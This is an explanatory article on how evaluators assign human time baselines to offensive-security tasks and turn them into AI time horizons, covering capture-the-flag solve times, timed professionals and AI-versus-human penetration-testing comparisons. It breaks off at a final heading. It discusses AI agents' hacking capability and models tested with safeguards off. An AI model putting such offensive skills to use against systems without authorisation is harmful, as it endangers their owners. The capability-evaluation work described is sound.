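# Human expert time baselines for offensive security tasks

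## What a human time baseline is and how it becomes a time horizon

A human time baseline is the time an evaluator assigns to a task for a person of a stated skill level to complete it. Evaluators use these baselines to measure what AI models can do. They give a model tasks of many lengths, record which ones it completes, and report the human time at which it succeeds at a set rate, usually 50% or 80%. This figure is the model's time horizon. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 for software work. Evaluators have since applied it to offensive security, which involves breaking into computer systems with or without their owners' permission. The measure requires a human time for every task, and evaluators get these times for hacking tasks in quite different ways.

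### Offensive security tasks

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system should forbid. For example, a login form may treat typed text as a database command, or a program may write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Finding a vulnerability is a separate task that is hard to time, because the searcher often cannot tell in advance whether there is one to find. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses the vulnerability to do what should be forbidden. Developing an exploit can take much longer than finding the vulnerability, because many bugs crash a program, but turning a crash into control of the machine is separate work. Reverse engineering, which often comes before both tasks, means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code.

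Many test tasks isolate one of these skills. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private set of such tasks from a company that tests AI models. The skills tested include analyzing cryptography, attacking compiled programs and dissecting network protocols. Other tasks come from capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which contestants break a system to obtain a secret string, the flag, that proves they succeeded. Flags suit automatic testing because a run either produces the right string or does not.

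Attacking a whole network takes many steps. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists the usual stages: the attacker gathers information, gets in, secures a stable presence, collects credentials, raises its privileges and moves to other machines, typically until it controls the system that manages everyone's accounts. Evaluators reproduce this in a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must chain the steps to reach a goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one with 32 steps and has also built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models, with their safeguards off, solved the hardest range in every completed run, although its builders had not deliberately included a way in.

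### Why use human hours

A model's score depends on which tasks are in the set, so a percentage tells a reader who hasn't seen the tasks very little. Human completion times give that reader a sense of how hard the tasks are. In *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, the best models of the day completed tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes when working without step-by-step guidance. The hardest task had taken a team 24 hours and 54 minutes.

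Human times also put different task sets on a common scale. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, regard this anchoring to an outside scale as the key idea of the method. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score without such an anchor. That index can include more benchmarks, but its units have little meaning outside the index.

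One could instead measure a task's length by the model's steps, tool calls, tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes) or minutes on the clock, but an error-prone model takes more steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a twenty-operation task that repeated failures stretch to eighty, so the observed length partly measures error. A human time stays the same when the model changes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* similarly defends human baselines as more objective than the alternatives, but acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

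### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is the standard account of the method. METR first released it as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

1. Give each task a human time, t. METR paid professionals to attempt most of its longer tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which for two people who needed one hour and four hours is two hours.
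2. Run the model on every task several times (about eight, in the original work) and mark each run as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve for the chance of success as tasks get longer:

   P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

4. Read off h, the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. Repeat for other models, and plot each model's h against its release date.

In the formula, t is known, and logistic regression estimates h and b for each model by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b), whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

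The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so t = h / 2^(1.386/b). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope in the original task suite at roughly 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, consistent with the fourfold to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues report. The 80% horizon is therefore less of an independent measurement than it looks. One of the method's developers, writing for METR (2026), points out that a model that improves only on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

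On the final plot, horizons have tended to fall near a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, which means they have grown exponentially. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The pace has since picked up. AISI calculates from METR's later results that the 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

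The curve comes from item response theory, the statistics behind standardized exams. Exam designers use students' answers to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student. METR estimates only ability and sets the difficulty of each task equal to the logarithm of its human time, so the fit can't correct a human time that is wrong.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model attempts each of five tasks ten times. Each task takes a human four times as long as the one before, so that the logarithms of the times are whole numbers.

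| Invented task | Human time t | log₂ of t in minutes | Successes in 10 runs | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a password from recorded network traffic | 4 min | 2 | 9 | 92% |
| Get past a login form that passes typed text to a database | 16 min | 4 | 8 | 77% |
| Reverse engineer a program that checks licence keys | 64 min | 6 | 5 | 50% |
| Write an exploit for a known memory bug in a server | 256 min | 8 | 2 | 23% |
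| Find and exploit an unknown flaw in a home-made cipher | 1,024 min | 10 | 1 | 8% |

The successes are symmetric about the middle task, so h is 64 minutes. The best-fitting slope is 0.6. The 80% horizon is 64 divided by 2^(1.386/0.6), or about 5, which gives roughly 13 minutes, though the set contains no 13-minute task. If the developer's next model comes out twelve months later with an h of 256 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice in a year, so its doubling time is six months.

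If the evaluator had timed people who needed half as long on every task, each model's successes would be the same, but the horizons would drop to 32 and 128 minutes. The doubling time would still be six months. An error that was proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones would change the doubling time too.

### Reading the number

The hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for a human, not how long a model can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against confusing the two, because models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

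A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may reliably succeed at some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others. METR tested this with GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Success evidently depends in large part on features of the task other than its length.

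A time horizon also depends on the test setup. AISI says its 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is for 80% success with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and applies only to work that resembles the tasks in its set. The token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, can change the horizon substantially. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a study by Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

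Individual horizons are imprecise even within one setup. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Equal ratios between horizons may also not represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's software tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly the same difficulty for models, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A set of security tasks could have a similar range of nearly equal difficulty at different lengths, or have none.

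### What "the time a human takes" leaves open

Suppose a contest opens at noon on Saturday. Two teammates work together on a challenge for three hours and stop for the night, and one of them solves it at ten on Sunday morning after two more hours of work. The elapsed time from the opening to the solution is 22 hours. Someone was working for five of those hours, and the team's combined working time is eight person-hours. Each figure is a valid measure of how long the challenge took, but none is the time one person would have needed alone.

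Published figures mix these units. The 24 hours and 54 minutes in *Cybench* is a first solve time ("first blood"), the elapsed time until the first team in the competition solved the challenge. Records of real intrusions can be even further from working time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that attackers in 2025 were inside a network for a median of 14 days before detection, which depends at least as much on the defenders as on the attacker's effort. METR's horizon is meant to represent serial labour by one person, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, trying one known exploit on a thousand servers is a short task.

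A baseline also depends on which humans were timed. A first solve time comes from the fastest team in a competition, while an average over a few hired professionals is closer to the typical time for the pool they came from. METR acknowledges that top engineers would beat the people it timed.

Familiarity with the target can affect how long a task takes more than talent does. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', and METR now advises reading its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. Familiarity makes the same kind of difference for penetration testers (people paid by companies to attack their systems) when they test a product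 they have broken before rather than one they have never seen.

Evaluators must also decide what help the human gets. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as models get, but it barred AI assistance in one of its task suites and allowed it in another. Hints can change a security task altogether. For example, a description that names the vulnerable function removes the need to search for it, which may have been most of the work.

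Finally, METR drops failed human attempts, partly because its contractors often quit for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as a pay scheme that rewarded moving on to an easier task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts and got horizons 28–47% longer. METR also estimates that using arithmetic instead of geometric means would add about 25% to the average human time. ErnestScribbler regards these choices as judgement calls and thinks it matters most to make them consistently.

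### Where the hours come from

Evaluators of hacking ability have settled on five answers, and often combine them.

Some baselines use times from competitions, where skilled people have already attempted the tasks seriously and the organizers recorded how long they took. Researchers can also use competitions to compare a model with people directly, without converting the results into hours. Anthropic enters its model Claude in public competitions partly to compare it with competitors ranging from high school teams to professional security researchers.

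Others, such as METR, hire professionals and time them on the tasks. This measures how long a known person works on a task under known rules, but it costs money and requires experts' attention.

When nobody has been timed on a task, an expert can estimate how long it would take. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its cyber tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. METR's software suite also uses them, for 29% of its 228 tasks by Nguyen and Fithian's count.

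The fourth source is field records, which include logs of authorized attacks on companies, investigations of criminal intrusions, and the dates on which researchers found a vulnerability and had a working exploit for it. The targets are real, and the times recorded are usually elapsed time.

The remaining approach does not use human hours. Irregular sorts its private tasks into difficulty tiers and tracks the success rate in each. It reports steady improvement on easy and medium tasks over 18 months. For its cyber ranges, AISI reports how many steps a model completes and how often it reaches the end, and it leaves the ranges out of its time horizons.

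## Taking times from hacking competitions

Competitions are the cheapest source of human times. Hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same challenges, the organizers' servers record when each team submits a flag, and evaluators can copy the times afterwards. Contestants also have better reasons to persist than METR's paid contractors, who often quit. The first team to solve a challenge often gets extra points or a prize, and some prestige among other players. The fastest teams are also usually very skilled.

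Organizers' difficulty ratings are a weaker alternative to solve times because they are set before anyone has played, and each contest has its own scale. *Cybench* judges a challenge called Cell, which has the top difficulty rating in a set of university-level tasks, to be comparable to one of its own tasks with a first solve time of 45 minutes, far below the top of its range.

First solve times also predict which tasks are hard for models. *Cybench* tested seven models in 2024. Without guidance, they solved between them eight of the 11 tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, and none of the 29 tasks with longer times. This is good evidence that the times put tasks in roughly the right order, but it is no evidence that the minutes are accurate, because the order would be the same if every time were ten times longer.

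### How *Cybench* chose and timed its tasks

*Cybench* started with contests aimed at professionals and scored each on how many of its challenges still worked, how easy they were to run, and how good the published solutions were. It took 17 tasks from Cyber Apocalypse 2024, run by the training company Hack The Box, 12 from two editions of SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from HKCert, a Hong Kong contest. It chose tasks whose first solve times rise fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

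In the two-minute task, the contestant finds the flag by running a standard command that lists the readable text in a program file. The longest task is one of 16 cryptography challenges. Only two of the 40 tasks are in the category that contests call exploitation, which covers taking control of a program or machine. A time horizon based on *Cybench* therefore reflects skill at solving cryptographic puzzles more than skill at writing exploits.

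The researchers reconstructed the times differently depending on the contest. SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF automatically announced every first solve, so the researchers subtracted each challenge's release time from the time of its announcement. Hack The Box showed when each team had solved each challenge but did not list first solves, so they looked up the eight teams that had solved everything and took the earliest of their eight times for each challenge. Any of the other 4,485 teams could have been faster, so these 17 figures are upper limits on the true first solve times.

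The HKCert times are educated guesses. At 4 hours 52 minutes into the contest, organizers announced that four teams had solved a web challenge called MOTP. A second batch of challenges had come out at the four-hour mark, and the organizers had labelled MOTP as easy, so the researchers assumed it was in that batch and recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first batch, the time should be 5.6 times as long. MOTP is the longest task that any model in the study solved, and the model had the help of step-by-step questions.

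### What the clock records

First-solve times are measured from a challenge's release, so they include any time the solving team spent on other challenges before finishing that one. Cyber Apocalypse 2025 had 62 challenges and an average of just over two people per team, so teams had to leave most challenges until later. This inflates first-solve times less when many teams compete, because some team will probably start on each challenge straight away.

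It affects the typical team much more. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the median solve in the company's 2024 contest for businesses came 1,564 minutes (26 hours) after the start. Teams presumably spent most of that time on other challenges, sleep and their jobs.

An alternative is to take the median time from when a team first opens a challenge to when it submits the flag. This excludes most of the waiting before a team opens the challenge, and describes a typical solver instead of the fastest one. But it still counts time when the team has set the challenge aside, and if a team opens every challenge in the first ten minutes to look around, its times are measured almost from the start of the contest.

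The median also leaves out teams that never find the flag. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 958 human teams tried at least one challenge in the company's NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, and only 441 solved any. So the median solver of a hard challenge is much better than the median entrant.

Teamwork makes a task look shorter, because a leaderboard shows elapsed time instead of person-hours. Teams in the 2026 edition of picoCTF, a large contest for students, had nearly five members on average, and a leaderboard doesn't record who worked on what. Waiting has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel on any given challenge.

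A challenge that no team solves has no solve time. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that nobody solved "Kiddy Tags – 1" at the 2025 Dragos contest, a 48-hour event on industrial control systems with over 1,200 teams. Evaluators who drop such challenges lose the hardest ones. It would be better to record the time as "more than 48 hours", which survival analysis can handle. Either way, a contest can't measure solve times longer than its own duration.

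### The fastest of many

Even if it is measured perfectly, a first solve time can be far below the typical solve time because it is the fastest of all the teams' times. The gap depends on the number of teams and how much their times vary.

Suppose that team times on a challenge are log-normal, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve. Let m be the median time and s the standard deviation of the logarithms. Then a team's time T satisfies

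ln T = ln m + s · Z

where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The fastest of N teams is the one with the lowest Z. If z is the average size of the most extreme of N such draws in one direction, then the lowest Z averages −z, and

fastest time ≈ m · exp(−s · z)

With s = 1, about two thirds of teams finish within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The table gives the fastest time as a share of the median for this spread and two others.

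| Teams (N) | z | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 46% | 21% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 29% | 8% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

If the median team would need ten hours and s is 1, the first solve comes after about 49 minutes among 100 teams and about 23 minutes among 1,000. The contests that supplied *Cybench*'s challenges had roughly 500 to 4,500 teams. At s = 1, the first solve of the same challenge would take nearly twice as long in the smallest of these contests as in the largest.

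The formula assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that once you know the median and the spread, one team's time doesn't help you predict another's. Real teams use the same public tools, read the same write-ups and get stuck until the same hint comes out. If this dependence makes 1,000 teams behave like 100 independent ones, the fastest takes 8% of the median instead of 4%. N should also count only the teams that actually try the challenge early on, which could be a small fraction of those registered. The log-normal curve must also fail for very short tasks, since it predicts that the fastest of 1,000 teams would finish a five-minute task in 12 seconds, which is barely enough time to read the description.

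The spread matters more than the size of the field, and it probably differs between challenges. An easy challenge might have s = 0.5, because everyone follows the same steps, while a hard one that depends on a sudden insight might have s = 1.5. The fastest of 1,000 teams would then take 20% of the median time on the first and 0.8% on the second, so no single multiplier could correct both. An evaluator would need the full distribution of solve times on each challenge, which could be estimated from many leaderboards. A separate question is whether an evaluator should want a typical team's time at all, and it matters for Palisade Research's time horizon from Cyber Apocalypse and for the re-timing of *Cybench* tasks.

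### First bloods on 423 machines

Besides contests, Hack The Box runs a year-round platform where players race to take over newly released machines, which are simulated computers with deliberate weaknesses. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* analyzes first bloods, or first successful solves, on 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. Each machine has one first blood for gaining a foothold ("user") and another for gaining full control ("root"). Different players often win the two, and on 37 machines the first root came no later than the first user, so the gap between the two times doesn't measure how long one person needed to raise their privileges.

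The median times to full control were as follows, split at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Difficulty | Machines (before / after) | Median before | Median after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 / 43 | 55 min | 29 min | −47% |
| Medium | 96 / 47 | 106 min | 73 min | −32% |
| Hard | 66 / 32 | 261 min | 191 min | −27% |
| Insane | 43 / 15 | 927 min | 303 min | −67% |

Over the whole period, times to full control fell by about 16.5% a year, although release date explains only 12% of the variation between machines. Security Boulevard attributes much of the fall to AI but acknowledges that the data cannot prove it. One of its arguments is that a growing community of players would have shortened times about equally at all difficulty levels, whereas times fell most on the hardest machines.

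I don't think the data support that argument, and the formula above shows why it fails.

Growth from 100 to 1,000 players shortens the first-blood time by 31% when s = 0.5 and by 67% when s = 1.5. If times on hard machines are more spread out, a larger community alone would shorten first-blood times most on the hardest machines. The drops in the table also don't rise steadily with difficulty, and the largest is based on 15 recent machines.

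The before-and-after comparison doesn't show a sudden break either. The midpoints of the two periods are more than four years apart, long enough for a steady decline of 16.5% a year to cut times by a little over half. Times fell by less than that at three of the four levels. Whatever caused the decline, an evaluator who combines first bloods from 2018 and 2025 is combining times measured on different scales.

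### Speed ratios against first bloods

Several developers have directly compared their AI agents with first bloods. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source agent framework from the company Alias Robotics and reports that it was 11 times faster than humans overall across 54 exercises. This figure is the total human time divided by the total agent time, using the best human time and the best-performing combination of model and agent design for each exercise. People could step in to guide the agent.

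A ratio of totals depends mostly on the longest times. On 18 short Hack The Box challenges, the first-blood times add up to almost ten days and the agent's times to under 42 minutes, a ratio of 346. Three challenges account for 95% of the human total, and Hack The Box rates all three "very easy". The first blood on one of them, SpookyPass, took 4 days 19 hours, and the agent needed 19 seconds. Presumably the clock was running while hardly anyone was trying. Without these three challenges the ratio falls to about 20, and the median of the 18 individual ratios is only about 4.5. Another first blood was oddly fast, at 10 seconds.

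On 11 full machines, where players race seriously, the same agent was slower than the first blood on all but one and took about 1.7 times as long in total. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the machines are the more realistic benchmark because people compete harder on them. The machines were also more difficult and needed longer chains of steps, so competition may not explain the whole difference. But a first-blood time of several days on a very easy challenge can't be a measure of human working time.

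Live contests give a fairer comparison because everyone starts at the same time. At the Dragos contest, the agent reached 10,000 points after 5.42 hours, and the fastest human team reached that score about ten minutes later. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the agent as 37% faster, but they compared its points per hour with the average of five human teams, one of which took over 20 hours to reach the same score.

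### AI use by competitors

A first solve time measures human speed only if humans solved the challenge. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* reports that in an April 2025 contest between AI agents and people, five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges, often within minutes of the first human solve. The Alias Robotics agent was the first to solve one challenge, four minutes ahead of a human team. That contest labelled its AI teams, but most leaderboards don't show how a team found the flag.

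The sharpest change is in Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) found that the median first solve time for picoCTF's hard challenges fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The share of hard challenges that the field solved rose from 5–7% to over 18%. The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so their ranking depended only on speed.

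An increase in the number of teams could hardly explain this. Even with a wide spread of s = 1.5, an eightfold drop in the fastest time would require growing from a few thousand teams to roughly a million, and picoCTF had 2,978 teams in 2026. Easier challenges could have contributed. Kearns and colleagues did not observe which tools people used for each solve, but they consider AI the most plausible main cause. Their 2026 logs also show automated scanning and bursts of wrong flags at speeds that don't look human.

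There is similar evidence from professional contests. In its 2026 contest for businesses, Hack The Box counted 93 accounts designated for AI agents. These accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one. The count would not include anyone who asked a chatbot for help and submitted the flag from their own account, so it is best treated as a minimum. The median solve came 827 minutes after the start, down from 1,564 two years earlier, though the company warns that the mix of challenges and competitors also changed.

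NeuroGrid gives some idea of how much AI can shorten solve times. Going by median solve times, teams using AI were about 4.1 times as fast as human-only teams among the top 5% of teams, and about 1.4 times as fast among all teams that solved at least one challenge. The best human team nonetheless solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box does not explain how it checked that human-only teams used no AI, and if some did, the true advantage was larger.

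An evaluator also cannot get the human time by multiplying a mixed human-AI time by four. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and gave 41 participants an AI assistant that logged their messages. Teams handed over more and more of the work as the contest went on. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, and the best would have come second overall, for $96 in model fees. Some challenges that were hard for people were easy for the agents, and some were the reverse, so AI help changes which tasks take longer as well as how long each one takes.

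Leaderboards from open online contests in 2026 no longer give usable human times unless the organizers can establish who used AI. Older times are more reliable. The *Cybench* contests took place between 2022 and early 2024, and some players may already have used chatbots. But on their own, the models tested in 2024 solved no task with a human time above 11 minutes, so AI probably did little to shorten the longer times.

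The drawback of old challenges is that their solutions have been public for years. *Cybench* used contests that were recent at the time so that models would not have seen the answers in training, but that protection no longer holds for newer models. Evaluators therefore have to choose between older contests with reliable human times and new ones with unseen tasks but suspect times.

New contests could supply both if organizers controlled AI use. Security Boulevard recommends separate tracks for AI-assisted players and a box to tick when AI helped with a solve. It also points out that chess sites can detect engines from the recorded moves, whereas a hacking platform receives only a flag and a timestamp. Supervised, in-person contests would be more trustworthy, but they would lose much of the appeal of competition times because they would have far fewer entrants and cost money to run.

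## Timing professionals on the tasks themselves

An evaluator who wants trustworthy human times can also hire professionals and time them instead of using contest times, which come from teams whose size, tools and hours of sleep nobody recorded. The human time and the model's success rate should describe the same task under the same conditions, and only a timed baseline can ensure that. The evaluator can give a professional the same files and written instructions as the model, on the same kind of machine, and score the result with the same script.

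The evaluator also knows who the people are, can check whether they used AI, and learns how many of them failed. Human attempts expose broken tasks too. Kwa and colleagues made sure that at least one person had completed each task in METR's original suite, to confirm that the task was possible with the instructions given.

### METR's procedure

Most of METR's human times come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, 2025), a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR's first time horizon estimates used 97 of these tasks, and its current ones use 157. The security tasks include CTF challenges and reverse engineering compiled programs. In one of the hardest, the solver gets an altered version of MD5, an algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The solver must find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

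In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), David Rein, HCAST's lead author, explained that METR looks for people who would plausibly do this work, because timing random people who don't do it would be of little use. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, though the security and machine learning specialists have less than the software engineers.

The contractors work in the same software environment as the models. METR records their screens and audio, reviews the recordings for cheating, and discards attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It pays for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and a script scores the result. When a task has a continuous score, the person and the model must reach the same target.

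Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. That is three or four successes per timed task. They give the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, after different exclusions, so the success rate was between 51% and 62%. They pool the security tasks with the rest, so the success rate on security tasks alone could be quite different.

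METR chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task are roughly log-normal, so one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the models' results better.

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An eight-minute security task might therefore contain only four minutes of hacking. People also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding, a common step in network attacks that routes traffic through one machine to reach another. Models seldom need such reminders, so the time people spend on them has little to do with how hard a task is for a model.

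### What happens to the failures

METR drops failed attempts, which can make its estimate of how long a task takes people much shorter. Suppose six people attempt a task. Three finish, in 4, 6 and 9 hours, and the other three give up after 10. The geometric mean of the successful times is 6 hours, but only half of the people had finished after 9 hours, so the median person needed more than 9.

Survival analysis can use the failures. Medical researchers developed it for trials that end while some patients are still alive, and it treats each person who gave up as someone whose finishing time is unknown but longer than 10 hours. If times are log-normal, the analyst looks for the median and spread that maximize

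L = f(4) · f(6) · f(9) · [1 − F(10)]³

where f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t, and F(10) is the chance of finishing within 10 hours. The best fit has a median of 9.8 hours, 63% longer than METR's rule gives.

| Treatment of the three who gave up | Human time |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6.0 hours |
| Pretend they finished when they stopped, at 10 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Survival analysis | 9.8 hours |
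| Survival analysis, if they had stopped after 30 minutes | 6.0 hours |

The last row bears on METR's concern about contractors who quit for reasons irrelevant to a model. Survival analysis already gives little weight to someone who quits after 30 minutes, since hardly anyone would have finished by then. But it assumes that people who quit would have needed no longer than those still working at that point. If a contractor quits after seeing that the task is hopeless, this assumption fails and the 6-hour estimate is too low. Rein told AXRP that he was open to survival analysis in principle but thought METR would need more people per task to use it well. With only six people, changing one person's time could shift the result a lot.

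The bias grows with the length of the task because few people give up on a ten-minute exercise. METR's eight-hour limit makes it worse. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another that takes between 1 and 100, with all times equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so both get the same baseline, but the success rates would be 78% and 7%. Publishing the success rate beside each time would let readers see the difference.

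METR's contractors often failed. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same curve to the contractors' results as to the models' and estimated that a human paid for up to eight hours has a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up.

METR acknowledges that the contractors took longer because they were unfamiliar with their tasks, but this matters less for offensive security than for software engineering. An outside attacker usually lacks inside knowledge of the target too, so an unfamiliar contractor is a fair stand-in.

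Timing only those who succeed also ignores how few people can do a task. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, compared multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Either takes a couple of minutes for people who can do it, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that this is partly intended, because other benchmarks already measure how few people can do something, while time horizons are meant to leave out expertise and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. He acknowledged that some tasks fit this poorly, such as the MD5 task, which he said depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. He also thought METR had estimated that task's length without timing anyone.

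Many exploitation tasks are like the MD5 task. A specialist in memory corruption might take two hours to write an exploit that most penetration testers would never finish. Two hours is a correct time for that specialist, but a defender worried about who could attack them would probably care more about how rare such specialists are.

### Ten professionals on a live network

Most professional hacking has no known solution or definite end, unlike the tasks in a test suite. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had people and AI agents test a university's real computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They recruited ten security professionals through referrals and professional communities, paid each a flat $2,000, and asked for at least ten hours of work within four days of access. They told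 the professionals to find and document vulnerabilities as they would for a client, without doing damage. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

The professionals found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities between them, from 3 to 13 each, and each found at least one critical flaw that gave administrator-level access. The researchers scored each finding for technical complexity and severity, and ranked the people alongside several AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. They counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs. The better version came second overall, with nine valid findings out of eleven submitted.

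The people and agents used the same kind of machine, but they could not use it equally well. Eight of the ten people got into a Windows computer through a remote-control device with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. All ten missed a flaw in an old server because their browsers refused to load its login page, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A timed baseline for that server would have recorded ten failures, even though the task was easy with the right command.

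Lin and colleagues logged participants' active time from their typing and found no correlation with success. Active time was hard to measure because some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results, while others explored by hand as the scans ran. An evaluator has to decide whether to count time spent waiting for a scan as work. The top scorer had also researched the network extensively before receiving a machine, so some of that person's work came before timing began.

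The main obstacle to using the study as a baseline is its fixed time allowance. It measures how much people find in ten hours, whereas a time horizon needs the time taken to complete a specified task. The top scorer's 13 findings average 1.3 an hour, but they range from a default password to attacks that required much more work, so the average doesn't show how long any one of them took. Submission times don't show this either, because they include time spent on other machines. Most of the flaws were found by only one or two people, and the others may never have looked in the right place.

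RE-Bench shows one way to turn a fixed time limit into a human time baseline. Kwa and colleagues gave experts eight hours to get the best score they could, and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A model that reaches this mark counts as completing an eight-hour task. By the same method, the university network would be a single ten-hour task with a pass mark of 61, the professionals' average score. One version of ARTEMIS would pass with 95, and the other would fail with 53.

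This would yield one task for about 100 hours of professional work. The pass mark would also depend on how the researchers weighed different kinds of findings. The person who came third among the humans would have come first if only severity had counted. Setting each person a specific goal, such as gaining control of a named server, would give a clearer measure. Lin and colleagues did something similar with one version of ARTEMIS. They gave it hints of varying strength and up to two hours at a time to find four flaws that it had missed. They did not time people on the same assignments.

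An earlier test, in 2024, gave people more time. XBOW, a company that sells an AI penetration tester, gave five professionals 40 hours each to work through 104 web security exercises. The most experienced solved 85% and the next best 59%, while XBOW's system solved 85% in 28 minutes. XBOW ran the test itself and had an obvious stake in the result, and the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. As a baseline, the test has the same limitation. The best tester spent an average of 27 minutes per solved exercise, including time spent on unsolved ones, but some exercises could have taken five minutes and others five hours.

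### What non-experts' times can show

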